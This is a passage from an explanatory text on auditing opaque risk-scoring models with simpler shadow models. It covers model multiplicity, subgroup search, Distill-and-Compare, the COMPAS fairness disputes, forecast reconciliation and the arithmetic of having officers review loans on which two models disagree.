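The weak point is the stand-in, since the vendor may use a much less stable kind of model. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), neural networks of similar accuracy gave conflicting labels to up to about half of the cases. That figure includes every case on which any of the models disagreed, so it is higher than the rate for a typical pair. The biggest source of disagreement was the random weights from which training starts. If the vendor's model is a neural network, the analysts should use one as the stand-in and vary its starting weights as well as its training data. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that arbitrary differences between models that predict rearrest can also come from the training data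 or the learning procedure, as well as from the choice among equally accurate models.

### Searching many groups

The analysts had a reason to look at self-employed borrowers. If they had gone through every combination of occupation, region and age until something stood out, they would have needed stronger evidence, because some groups stand out by chance. Suppose each of 158 separate groups contains 20 borrowers and the true disagreement rate is 10% in all of them. Each group then has a 4% chance of showing a rate of 25% or more, so about seven probably will.

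The simplest safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold for statistical significance by the number of groups tested. With 158 groups, the usual threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.0003. The correction is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, since "self-employed" and "self-employed and under 30" often stand out together.

*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) used the Romano–Wolf procedure, which allows for overlap. Roughly, the analyst resamples the patients many times and each time records the largest gap that chance alone produces in any group. A group counts only if its real gap is larger than nearly all of these chance gaps. The analyst then sets aside the groups that pass and repeats the comparison for the rest.

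Adu Bonsu compared how well a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a logistic regression predicted in-hospital deaths among intensive care patients. He chose 158 patient groups in advance and drew 2,000 bootstrap samples. He required the two models' AUCs within a group to differ by more than 0.05, so that a tiny but statistically reliable gap would not count. Nine groups had gaps distinguishable from that minimum, but only one, patients with a cardiac diagnosis, had enough patients for an adequately powered test. Cardiac patients aged 80 or over ranked highest on an index that combines the size of the gap with the death rate, but there were too few of them to classify the group as high priority. In simulations, the method also detected gaps too readily in small groups, so a minimum group size matters as much as the correction.

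Some of the gaps may just reflect the logistic regression being a weaker model. Its overall AUC was almost 0.05 below that of the best model tried, more than the 0.02 difference Adu Bonsu had allowed between models considered about equally good.

Another safeguard is to search one half of the data and test on the other. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (Chiu, 2025) uses this kind of split to get valid tests for groups that an algorithm has found. Those groups are people who benefit unusually from a treatment, but the same reasoning applies here. If the lender searches 5,000 loans and finds one suspicious group, it needs only one test on the other 5,000, however many groups it examined in the search. The drawback is that each half contains only about 750 self-employed borrowers.

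### Finding the groups by rule

A computer can search for groups of loans on which the models disagree and describe them in readable rules. The most direct method is to mark each loan 1 if the models disagree and 0 if they agree, then train a small decision tree to predict the mark. Each branch that ends in a 1 is a rule for where they differ. This method uses the labels from both models and doesn't require loan outcomes or access to either model's internals.

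Precision and recall measure how good the rules are. Precision is the share of the cases they pick out on which the models disagree. Recall is the share of all disagreements that they pick out. The rule "self-employed" has a precision of 600/1,500, or 40%, and a recall of 600/1,000, or 60%. A tree might improve precision by adding a condition, such as "customer for less than two years", but would probably lose some recall.

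Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, used this method to compare random forests before and after a change in their training data. They shifted applicants' ages, salaries and education levels in an artificial loan-approval dataset. The tree produced four rules, each covering 1% to 2% of the applicants. All four applied only to applicants with salaries above about 170,800, extreme ages and particular levels of education, so they identified the inputs that had changed. On real electricity-market data, a similar abrupt shift produced about seven or eight rules with a precision of 86% and a recall of 82%. When the researchers added only slight random noise, recall fell to 25% because the disagreements were few and scattered.

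*Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023) presents a method intended to produce rules that also show where in each model's decision logic the difference arises. It approximates the two models with a pair of decision trees that share their upper branches. At each step, the algorithm chooses the question that best sorts the labels of both models together. The trees separate only when a single further question could sort one model's labels perfectly. Each rule consists of the shared questions followed by the questions where the trees separate.

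They tested the method on 26 pairs of models across 13 datasets. Building a separate tree for each model and listing every region where the two trees differed took 337 rules on average, too many to read. The joined trees needed 21, with about the same precision but 23% lower recall. They scored higher on average than a single tree trained directly on the disagreements, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the lender could reasonably use the single tree for a first look.

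How well the rules work depends heavily on the two models. The table gives the joined trees' results for census records, where the models predict income, and for home-equity credit.

| Data and models | Disagreement rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income: neural network and boosted trees | 20% | 96% | 88% |
| Income: neural network and decision tree | 8% | 46% | 16% |
| Credit: nearest neighbours and random forest | 23% | 40% | 13% |
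| Credit: boosted trees and random forest | 17% | 25% | 6% |

In the first row, about 18 short rules capture nearly all the disagreement. In the last row, the rules miss 94% of it, and their precision of 25% is not much better than the 17% the lender would get by picking borrowers at random. One would expect retraining noise to produce scattered disagreement like this, but it could also come from a pattern that is too complicated for a short rule or that depends on an input missing from the data.

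Haldar and colleagues also applied the method to an advertising model that its developers had adjusted for bias. The original model predicted too many sales among people who did not own their homes, which the adjustment was meant to correct. The joined trees showed that the adjusted model predicted some sales that the original had not among non-homeowners younger than 25 or older than 34.

Chouldechova and G'Sell search for a more specific kind of difference. Among only the people who were not rearrested, they calculate the share whom the model had labelled high-risk, known as the false positive rate, and take the gap in that rate between Black and white defendants. They then measure how much the gap changes from one model to the other:

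Δ = (Black rate − white rate) under model 2 − (Black rate − white rate) under model 1

Their algorithm tests whether Δ varies with age, sex, the seriousness of the charge and several counts of juvenile offences. It splits the defendants on the characteristic with the strongest evidence of variation, then repeats this within each part. It stops when a part would become too small or when no split passes a Bonferroni-corrected test. Finally, it merges groups whose differences are too small to matter. In a hypothetical lending example with a large dataset, this step merged three groups with values of Δ between −0.006 and 0.006, which were statistically significant but made no practical difference.

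The algorithm found seven groups when it compared COMPAS with the count of prior offences. Among young men, the racial gap in false positives was large under COMPAS and close to zero under the count. The paper describes no second sample for confirming the groups, so the search may have exaggerated some of the differences. The method can search characteristics that neither model uses as inputs, so a lender could search by region or by the branch that made the loan.

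A more recent method, from Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, looks for rules that describe where two populations differ most. They also use it to compare the prediction errors of two models. It looks for the rule that maximises:

size × difference − λ × remaining dependence

Size is an average of the shares of the two populations that the rule covers, and difference measures how far apart their outcomes are within the group. The last term penalises a rule if the outcome still varies with other inputs inside the group, and the analyst chooses the penalty's weight, λ. If the vendor's model and the scorecard differed only on self-employed borrowers with less than two years as customers, the rule "self-employed" would cover more loans than a rule that also included the two-year limit. But it would be penalised because errors within the group would still depend on how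 long the borrower had been a customer. With a large enough λ, the search would select the narrower rule, and the lender would have fewer files to examine.

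## What can be learned when only recorded scores are available?

An outside checker may have only a file of past cases, while the lender can also question its vendor and wait for more loans to mature. When ProPublica studied COMPAS in 2016, it got its records from Broward County through a public records request, not from the company that sells the tool. The file contained defendants' scores, later arrests and some personal details. It may not have contained every input COMPAS used, and ProPublica could not submit a new case to find out.

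Tan and colleagues designed Distill-and-Compare for files like this one. In machine learning, distillation means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. Other researchers analysed the same records differently and reached conflicting conclusions about age, race and criminal history.

### Two models from one file

The first step is to train a mimic on the recorded scores. If S is the score of a case, Ŝ is the mimic's prediction of it and T is the number of cases, training makes the average squared error as small as possible:

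mimic error = (1/T) Σ (S − Ŝ)²

The second step is to train an outcome model on the same cases and inputs. Its penalty for each case is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If a borrower defaults, the penalty is 0.69 for a model that predicted a 50% chance of default and 4.6 for one that predicted a 1% chance.

Both are additive models of the same type, since there is no obvious way to subtract, say, one decision tree from another.

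Before training the mimic, Tan and colleagues rescale any score that lacks a straight-line relationship with the log-odds of the outcome. The Chicago police score and the ratings of Lending Club, an online lender, needed this step, but COMPAS scores did not. Tan and colleagues suggest two reasons why a score might lack this relationship. The people in the file may differ from those in the original training data, or the score's owner may have stretched the part of the scale that matters most for decisions.

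The last step is to subtract the outcome model's curves from the mimic's and put a confidence interval on each difference. To see how much the curves vary, Tan and colleagues refit both models on many different splits of the records. The 95% interval at a given input value is then:

difference ± 1.96 √(V₁ + V₂ − 2C)

V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two curves at that value, and C is their covariance, which measures how much they vary together when the records change. Suppose the lender finds that self-employment adds 0.40 more to the log-odds in the mimic than in the outcome model, with V₁ = 0.01, V₂ = 0.04 and C = 0.01. The interval runs from 0.06 to 0.74, so the difference is distinguishable from zero. If the lender ignored the covariance, the interval would run from −0.04 to 0.84, and the lender would dismiss the difference as possible noise.

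Each interval applies to only one value of one input. If the lender examines the age curve at 50 ages, it should expect two or three of the 95% intervals to miss the true difference by chance. The method tends to overestimate the variance, which partly makes up for this.

A difference between the curves is informative only if the mimic follows the scores closely and the outcome model predicts well. Otherwise, the difference may come from a weakness in either shadow model.

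### Checks on scores whose inputs are known

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on a simple score that other researchers had proposed for New York police stops. It estimates whether the person stopped has a weapon by adding 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. They scored 126,457 stops from 2012, each described by 40 inputs, and trained a mimic on the scores. The mimic recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other input a weight of zero.

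The Chicago police score was a harder test because its formula was secret. The police had released 16 inputs and named the 8 that the score used. The mimic's curves were flat for the other 8, which included race and sex. The outcome model's curves for those 8 were not flat, so those inputs carried information about shootings that the score did not use. This check assumes that the police described their model correctly.

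In both tests, the file contained all the inputs the score used. The tests therefore give good reason to trust the method when the records are complete, but they don't show how it behaves when important inputs are missing.

In the Lending Club audit, which covered loans issued between 2007 and 2011, the outcome model added more risk for having a mortgage in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the US housing crisis, than in later years. The mimic showed much less of this pattern. Tan and colleagues suggest that Lending Club may have been slow to update its model as conditions changed, but they had no access to the model to confirm this.

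### The COMPAS audit

The COMPAS file had fewer than 7,000 usable records. Tan and colleagues did not know whether COMPAS used race, but they included it as an input because a model can reproduce a racial pattern through other inputs. They compared the mimic and outcome curves for four inputs.

| Input | Mimic compared with outcome model | Possible explanations from Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
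| Prior offences | Nearly the same | |
| Age 18 or 19 | Low risk in the mimic, highest risk in the outcome model | Few records (3% were aged 18 to 20), or COMPAS does not combine age with other inputs |
| Age over 70 | Intervals do not overlap | Few records (0.5%), or the developer kept the score simple at extreme ages |
| Race | Higher risk for Black defendants and lower for white defendants than outcomes suggest | Inputs missing from the file |
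| Sex | Higher risk for women and lower for men than outcomes suggest | Few records of women (19%) |

Missing inputs could also explain the differences in age and sex. For race, Tan and colleagues add that the outcomes may reflect past discrimination. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the outcome model overstates their risk, and the true discrepancy is larger than the curves show.

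The explanation about combining inputs is the least obvious. When Tan and colleagues allowed pairs of inputs in the model, very young age interacted strongly with sex, the seriousness of the charge and length of stay. Suppose 18-year-olds facing serious charges are very likely to be arrested again and those facing minor charges are not. A model needs a contribution for age and charge together to lower the predicted risk for the second group alone, because a contribution for age by itself applies equally to all 18-year-olds.

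The raw counts support the outcome model's curve for the youngest defendants. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* gives figures for 7,214 people in the Broward data. Within two years, police rearrested 173 of the 220 people aged 18 to 20, or 79%, and 47% of those over 20. These rates may be inaccurate. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in the datasets that ProPublica built to study rearrest within two years. But the error would have to be very large, or affect one age group much more than the other, to account for a gap of more than 30 percentage points.

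A more serious problem is that the mimic did not reproduce COMPAS well. Its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was about 2 points on the 1-to-10 scale. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES*, so a 2-point error is often enough to change the label. If the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, predicting 5.5 for everyone would give a typical error of 2.9, and the mimic would have explained only about half of the variation in the scores.

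More flexible models did little better than a linear one. The typical error was 2.11 for the linear model, 2.00 for an additive model with pairs and 2.02 for a random forest. The amount of data also made little difference. Adding 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes reduced the additive model's error from 2.0 to 1.98, and cutting the training data to 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. Tan and colleagues concluded that missing inputs were probably a bigger problem than the amount of data.

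### Testing for missing inputs

They also devised a statistical test for missing inputs, which compares the two shadow models' errors. Suppose the lender's vendor uses applicants' savings, which the lender's file does not include. Borrowers with large savings will get lower risk scores from the vendor than the mimic predicts and will default less often than the outcome model predicts, because neither shadow model has information about savings. Both models will tend to overestimate risk for the same people, so their errors will be positively correlated. The paper leaves the choice of error measure open, but the reasoning is clearest with signed errors.

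The table gives 95% intervals for two measures of correlation. Pearson's measure looks for a straight-line relationship, and Spearman's compares ranks.

| Score | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.10 to 0.13 | 0.10 to 0.14 |
| Lending Club | 0.00 to 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Stop-and-frisk | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.01 |
| Chicago police | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.03 |

Only COMPAS has a correlation clearly above zero. At 0.115, it is small, with one set of errors accounting for about 1% of the variation in the other. But rearrest depends so much on chance that even an important missing input might produce only a small correlation.

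The same correlation could arise in other ways. If the file lists two prior offences for a man who has twelve, and COMPAS used the correct number, both shadow models will underestimate him. Both models may also be too simple to capture a pattern that COMPAS and the outcomes share, although this is less likely because the random forest imitated COMPAS no better. The scores may also affect the outcomes. If officers supervise high-scoring people more closely and so arrest them more often, people with unexpectedly high scores will also have unexpectedly many arrests. If an analyst compares only the sizes of the errors, they may correlate simply because both models are least accurate for the same kinds of people.

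The test can also fail to detect a missing input, so a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one. If COMPAS used an answer that has no bearing on rearrest, leaving it out would make the mimic worse but not the outcome model, and the two models' errors would remain unrelated. Tan and colleagues do not report removing a known input, such as the suspicious object in the police stops, to see whether the test would detect its absence.

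For COMPAS, the developer's documentation gives stronger evidence. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) uses it to list the questionnaire items behind each part of the score. COMPAS scores general and violent reoffending separately. Even after adding probation records from the county clerk, Rudin and colleagues could calculate only 4 of the 26 items behind the general score and 11 of the 26 behind the violent one. They had none of the 12 items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse.

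### A model with two inputs

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, built a model to predict rearrest rather than to imitate COMPAS. It was nearly as accurate as COMPAS with only two inputs, which Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) identifies as age and the number of prior convictions.

Dressel and Farid also asked 400 people online to predict rearrest from short descriptions of real defendants. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that these people were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion about COMPAS from the same study, arguing that it had been more accurate than individual people and as good as a group of 20.

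COMPAS's developer, equivant (formerly Northpointe), made three objections in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. First, the risk assessment uses only six inputs, not the 137 that Dressel and Farid had reported. Most of the questionnaire's 137 items concern a person's needs. Second, Dressel and Farid had probably tested their model on the data they used to build it, which would exaggerate its accuracy. Third, the match in accuracy between their model and COMPAS confirmed that COMPAS worked well.

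The first objection is a fair correction, though an "input" can apparently be a subscale that summarises several answers. The second is weak even if the company guessed correctly about the testing, because a linear model with two inputs has only two weights and a constant to fit, so it is unlikely to overfit thousands of records. The third is compatible with Dressel and Farid's result, because a tool can predict reasonably well and still be no better than a much simpler one.

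Their result gives a court reason to ask what the longer questionnaire adds. It doesn't show that COMPAS works like the two-input model, because models of similar accuracy can rate many people differently, as happened with COMPAS and the count of prior offences that Chouldechova and G'Sell used.

### Another way to read the age curve

Rudin and colleagues think Tan and colleagues probably chose the right type of model for COMPAS but could not trust its curves. If age is correlated with answers missing from the data, a mimic model will use age as a substitute for those answers, and its age curve will combine the effect of age with the effect of the missing answers.

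Their alternative, which they first released as a preprint in 2018, starts from a formula in the developer's guide for practitioners. The violent score is:

score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The weights are secret. The last three inputs are subscales, and Rudin and colleagues assume that none of them can lower the score. Among 30-year-olds, the lowest score should therefore belong to someone whose first arrest was at 30 and who has the least risky answers to everything else. That person's score reflects age alone. They plotted the raw scores, which COMPAS later converts to the 1-to-10 scale, against age and traced the lowest score at each age. According to the formula in the guide, these points should lie on a straight line.

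The age contribution to the general score followed a curve, falling by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year from then to 50, and 0.021 a year after that. Aging ten years therefore lowered a 20-year-old's score by 0.56 points but a 55-year-old's by only 0.21. The violent score fell even more steeply among the youngest defendants, by 0.205 points a year up to about age 22.

Missing answers distort this method less, because a risky answer raises a person's score without moving the lowest points. But for most ages, the data must include at least one person with the least risky answers. Rudin and colleagues could check this for criminal history but not for work, education or substance abuse. If hardly any 18-year-olds have the least risky answers about work and education, part of the steep early slope could come from their answers rather than their age. The curves also depend on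 only about 100 people for each score.

The two analyses conflict most on the youngest defendants. Tan and colleagues' mimic associated ages 18 and 19 with low risk, whereas Rudin and colleagues found that age contributed most to the scores of the young. Both could describe the data correctly. Teenagers may score lower on items missing from the file, such as a history of drug treatment, which would make their age appear low-risk in the mimic.

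### Race

ProPublica gave two arguments that COMPAS was biased. First, as *Algorithmic fairness* recounts, Black defendants who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to have a higher-risk label. Second, race helped to predict COMPAS scores in the linear model.

In its *Response to ProPublica*, the developer, equivant, rejected the conclusion of racial bias. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also argued that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had not shown the tool to be biased.

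Rudin and colleagues answered the first argument with a simple model that predicts rearrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones, because the Black defendants in the data were younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33. The gap was larger for COMPAS, though Rudin and colleagues think age and other differences between the groups might explain it. A model can therefore produce unequal error rates without using race. Whether it is fair to use such a model is a separate question, which the age rule makes easier to discuss.

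To examine the second argument, they subtracted their estimated age contribution from the general score and tried to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. Adding race reduced the typical error only slightly for all four types of model they tried. With boosted trees, the error fell from 0.520 to 0.506 points. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race only weakly, if at all, once age and criminal history are taken into account.

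However, a small change in typical error can hide a noticeable gap between groups. If two groups are equally large and the scores of one are higher by a constant amount, leaving the group out of the model adds a quarter of the squared gap to the average squared error. For the boosted trees:

gap² / 4 = 0.520² − 0.506² ≈ 0.014

This gives a gap of about 0.24 points, the same amount that the age contribution falls over four years for a defendant under 33. The estimate is rough because race is correlated with the other inputs and the two errors are uncertain. A gap of that size also wouldn't show that COMPAS uses race, since the missing answers about work and education could produce it. But the small change in error doesn't rule out a racial difference that matters to defendants.

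### Criminal history and possible data errors

Tan and colleagues found that the mimic and the outcome model had similar curves for prior offences. But after subtracting the effect of age, Rudin and colleagues found no clear relationship between criminal history and the general score, and only a weak one for the violent score. They listed several possible reasons, including errors in their data and a COMPAS formula that relies more on other answers.

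Rudin and colleagues also found people with long criminal histories and very low scores. One man had 40 prior charges, including robbery and battery of police officers, and a violence score of 1, the lowest possible. Missing inputs can't easily explain a score that looks too low if only age and age at first arrest can reduce it, though they can explain one that looks too high, because the questionnaire may contain risk factors that the file does not. Rudin and colleagues suspected that someone had entered the wrong data or that COMPAS had left out part of the record, but they could not check without the questionnaires.

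In 2020, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied on behalf of the developer that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. One arrest can lead to many charges. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) repeated the analysis of the general score with arrests in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* and found a somewhat clearer relationship with criminal history. Their earlier finding of a weak relationship had therefore come at least partly from counting charges. They thought cleaner records might reveal more of the formula.

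Jackson and Mendoza also called the guide's formula a "clearly informal description" and said that discussing transformations of its inputs was beyond the guide's scope. They did not publish the transformations. Rudin and colleagues took these statements as a sign that COMPAS scores depend nonlinearly on age, as they had proposed. They also replied that a practitioner or reporter could easily take a published equation literally.

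The company also objected that the models supposedly tested without age still included age at first arrest, which is closely related to age. Rudin and colleagues said they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none, but conceded that it might have a complicated relationship with criminal history.

### What the scores could not settle

The recorded scores left at least three questions about COMPAS open. Researchers could not tell whether being 18 lowers a person's score or 18-year-olds tend to give less risky answers to questions missing from the file. With query access, they could have submitted the same answers with different ages. They also could not tell how much of the racial difference in scores comes from the items on work and education, because they had none of those answers. To find out which surprisingly low scores were mistakes, they would have needed to compare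 the completed questionnaires with court records.

Someone with enough access might have answered all three. According to Jackson and Mendoza, every agency that uses the tool already has full access to its risk variables, logic and scoring process. Rudin and colleagues point out that the people being scored do not. They describe Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole after an error in his COMPAS form. He found the error only afterwards, and because he could not see how COMPAS calculated the score, he could not show that the error had affected it.

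Later work has not settled the dispute. The company published another defence of the tool in 2024 (listed among the readings in CUNY's *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars*), and Rodà (2025) re-examined both sides' arguments and evidence nine years after ProPublica's report. Jurisdictions also use COMPAS for purposes the Broward studies did not cover. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026) notes that the tool has a scale for predicting misconduct in jails and prisons, but that most validation studies have focused on reoffending after release.

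## Why should a divergence be investigated rather than treated as an error?

Researchers who compared models on the Broward County records had several explanations for most of the gaps they found, including missing inputs, sparse records and past discrimination. The lender has the same difficulty with its self-employed borrowers. The scorecard and the vendor's model disagree about 40% of them. There are at least five possible explanations, and siding with the scorecard would certainly help under only one of these explanations.

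### Five possible causes

| Cause | How it might affect self-employed borrowers | Result if the lender sides with the scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| The opaque model is wrong | Business income arrives as a blank field, and the vendor's model treats it as zero | The lender avoids the vendor's mistakes |
| The shadow model is too crude | The scorecard takes no account of seasonal income | The lender adds mistakes |
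| Inputs or targets differ | The vendor counts a loan as in default after 90 days, the lender only after writing it off | The lender changes its definition of default without having decided to |
| The opaque model has valid extra information | The vendor sees bank transactions, including a fall in sales | The lender loses a useful warning |
| The data cannot settle the case | Past loans fit both predictions about equally well | The lender swaps one arbitrary choice for another |

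Several causes can operate at once. A crude scorecard and a blank income field would probably affect many of the same people.

Radiotherapy has long experience with shadow calculations that are too crude. A clinic's planning software calculates how much radiation the machine should deliver, in monitor units, and staff check the result with a simpler independent calculation. *Comparison of monitor unit calculations performed with a 3D computerized planning system* covers three years of such checks by "hand" calculation. It investigated the systematic differences, found no errors behind them, and attributed them to complex treatment geometry and the limits of the calculation methods.

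At the Tom Baker Cancer Centre in Canada, a plan goes to a physicist if the two calculations differ by more than 2% or 2 monitor units, whichever is larger. According to *Verifying monitor unit calculations for tangential breast fields*, fewer than 25% of beams fail this test at any site except the breast, where no beam agrees to within 2%. Breast doses are complicated to calculate because of the slanting beams and the shape of the body surface, and the planning software accounts for both. A clinic that treated every gap above 2% as a planning error would have rejected every breast plan.

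### Equally accurate models that disagree

Sometimes two models disagree because the data support both of them. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 people and two yes-or-no characteristics. Each of the four combinations describes 25 people, and the outcome occurs only for people with exactly one of the characteristics. A linear rule, which adds up points and applies a cut-off, can get at most three of the four combinations right. Four rules achieve this, each wrong about a different 25 people. Any two disagree about 50 people, and nobody gets the same label from all four.

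Marx and his co-authors propose two measures of this kind of model multiplicity. They start with the most accurate model of a given type, h₀, and consider every model h of that type whose error rate is at most ε higher. In the formulas, 1[…] equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match:

discrepancy = max over h of (1/n) Σ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

ambiguity = (1/n) Σ max over h of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

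Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose labels could change if an institution replaced h₀ with one other model. Ambiguity is the share whose labels would change under at least one of the other models. In the example, discrepancy is 50% and ambiguity is 100%, even when ε is zero.

They then calculated both measures for linear models on eight US datasets about rearrest and failure to appear in court. To measure ambiguity, they looked for the most accurate model that gave each person the opposite label, and counted the person if that model's error rate was within ε of the best model's. With ε at one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. For rearrest in ProPublica's data, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. The researchers fitted these models themselves, so the figures don't describe COMPAS.

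The choice of model can also affect one group more than another. In the data on violent rearrest, the label depended on that choice for 72.9% of Black defendants and 37.2% of white defendants.

A less thorough search can miss most of this disagreement. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings to the rearrest data, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. The lender's noise floor has the same limitation, because it comes from refitting models by one method on resampled loans. A divergence can therefore be well above the noise floor even when the data can't show which model is right.

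Newer work gives a milder picture. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* examines RisCanvi, a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Singh and Castillo built 78 alternative models of similar accuracy from records of 17,542 releases. The models gave quite different weights to the same inputs, but two chosen at random agreed on 91% of people. Most disagreements involved people close to the cut-off.

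These results differ from the American ones partly because the measures differ. The 91% is an average over pairs of models, whereas ambiguity counts everyone whose label differs in even one model. All 78 models gave the same label to nearly 70% of people, so the label depended on the choice of model for slightly more than 30%, which is within the American range.

Singh and Castillo accepted only models in which a worse answer never lowered the risk score and error rates were similar across groups, and they suggest that these restrictions may have reduced disagreement. But *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites earlier research in which group fairness requirements made individual predictions more arbitrary. The lender therefore can't assume that a fairness requirement will make its two models agree more often.

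### What outcomes can settle

Even with multiplicity, data can settle some disagreements between models. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) point out in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that two models can't both be right about a large group if their average predictions for it are far apart. Once the outcomes are known, at least one of those averages must turn out to be wrong.

Suppose the vendor's probabilities are much higher than the scorecard's for 600 of the lender's loans. The vendor's average for these loans is 45%, the scorecard's is 20%, and 30% of the borrowers defaulted. Both models were wrong about the group, but the vendor's was further off. The lender can't change the vendor's model, but it can subtract 15 percentage points from the vendor's probabilities for these loans. If none of them falls below zero, the average squared error over all 10,000 loans drops by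 the group's share times the square of the correction:

0.06 × 0.15² = 0.00135

The lender then looks for another large group on which the models still differ and repeats the process. It considers loans where the vendor's probability is higher separately from those where it is lower, so that opposite gaps don't cancel out. Every correction makes one of the models more accurate, so the process must eventually end, with few large gaps remaining.

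*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) reports 4,517 runs of the procedure on five datasets, including COMPAS and German credit records. The models in each pair were similarly accurate, but their probabilities differed by more than 20 percentage points in at least 5% of cases. The procedure needed only one to seven rounds. In nearly every run, no gaps of that size remained on held-out data, and the models' errors generally fell.

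These results are compatible with those of Marx and colleagues, who compared only linear models. A corrected model can be of a different type from the original. In the example with 100 people, a majority vote of the four rules labels everyone correctly, which no single linear rule can do.

However, the procedure tests averages and can't establish the risk of any one borrower. Roth and colleagues compare a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which God chose the wet days at random before time began, so that each day's weather is already settled. The rainfall records would look the same in both. The procedure therefore guarantees only that the two models will end up agreeing about most people, not that their shared predictions will be true.

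The test also requires both models to define default the same way. Even if a correction works, it doesn't identify the cause of the gap. Subtracting 15 points might compensate for a blank income field, but if the vendor repaired the field next month, the subtraction would introduce a new error.

### The arithmetic of 1,000 disputed loans

Suppose the vendor's model mislabels 8% of the 10,000 loans, the scorecard mislabels 12%, and both mislabel the same 5%. The two models then disagree on 1,000 loans. The vendor's model is wrong about 300 of these and the scorecard is wrong about the other 700.

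| | Loans | Vendor's model wrong | Scorecard wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models disagree | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| Models agree | 9,000 | 500 | 500 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **800 (8%)** | **1,200 (12%)** |

If the lender followed the scorecard whenever the two differed, it would in effect be using the scorecard for every loan, and its error rate would rise from 8% to 12%.

But the disagreements are a good place to look for the vendor's mistakes. The vendor's model is wrong on 30% of the disputed loans, compared with 5.6% of the others (500 of 9,000). The disputed loans make up a tenth of all loans but contain 37.5% of the model's errors.

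Now suppose that loan officers review every disputed loan and choose the right label for a share r of them. The lender keeps the 500 errors that both models make and adds the officers' own:

errors = 500 + 1,000 × (1 − r)

This total is lower than the vendor's 800 only if r is greater than 0.7. Officers who are right 80% of the time reduce it to 700, so the lender avoids one error for every ten reviews. Officers who are right 60% of the time raise it to 900, even though they do much better than the scorecard, which is right about only 30% of these loans. Even perfect officers would leave 500 errors, because they would not review the loans on which both models were wrong.

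The threshold is simply the share of disputed cases that the opaque model gets right. If e₁ is the opaque model's error rate, e₂ the shadow model's and b the share of cases that both get wrong, reviewers need:

r > (e₂ − b) / (e₁ + e₂ − 2b)

With the lender's figures, this is 0.07/0.10, or 70%. A more accurate opaque model usually makes the reviewers' job harder, because its errors cause fewer of the disputes.

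The accuracy officers need for their reviews to reduce errors can also differ between groups. Suppose the vendor's model is wrong about 240 of the 600 disputed loans to self-employed borrowers and 60 of the other 400. Officers need to be right more than 60% of the time about the self-employed, but more than 85% of the time about everyone else. If they are right 80% of the time about both groups, reviewing only the self-employed leaves 680 errors in total, while reviewing all 1,000 disputed loans leaves 700.

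All of this assumes that the lender knows how every loan turned out and that every error costs the same. For new applications, the lender has to estimate the 70% from past loans, so the estimate leaves out people it refused. It also needs to test whether its officers can beat that figure.

### When two models agree

The 9,000 loans on which the models agree contain 500 of the vendor's 800 errors, an error rate of 5.6%. If the two models made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong on only 96 loans (8% × 12%, or 0.96%), and the error rate among loans on which they agreed would be about 1.2%.

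Some shared errors are unavoidable, such as failing to foresee that a reliable borrower will fall ill and stop paying. But models also make the same mistakes when they share training data, labels or assumptions. In the US health programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, for example, a shadow model trained to predict cost would have underestimated the needs of the same sick Black patients as the opaque model did.

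The Catalan results suggest how often two models can agree and both be wrong. A simple model trained on the same records was right for only 65% of the people in the test. If the 78 alternatives did about as well, a typical pair was wrong for roughly a third of the people they agreed on.

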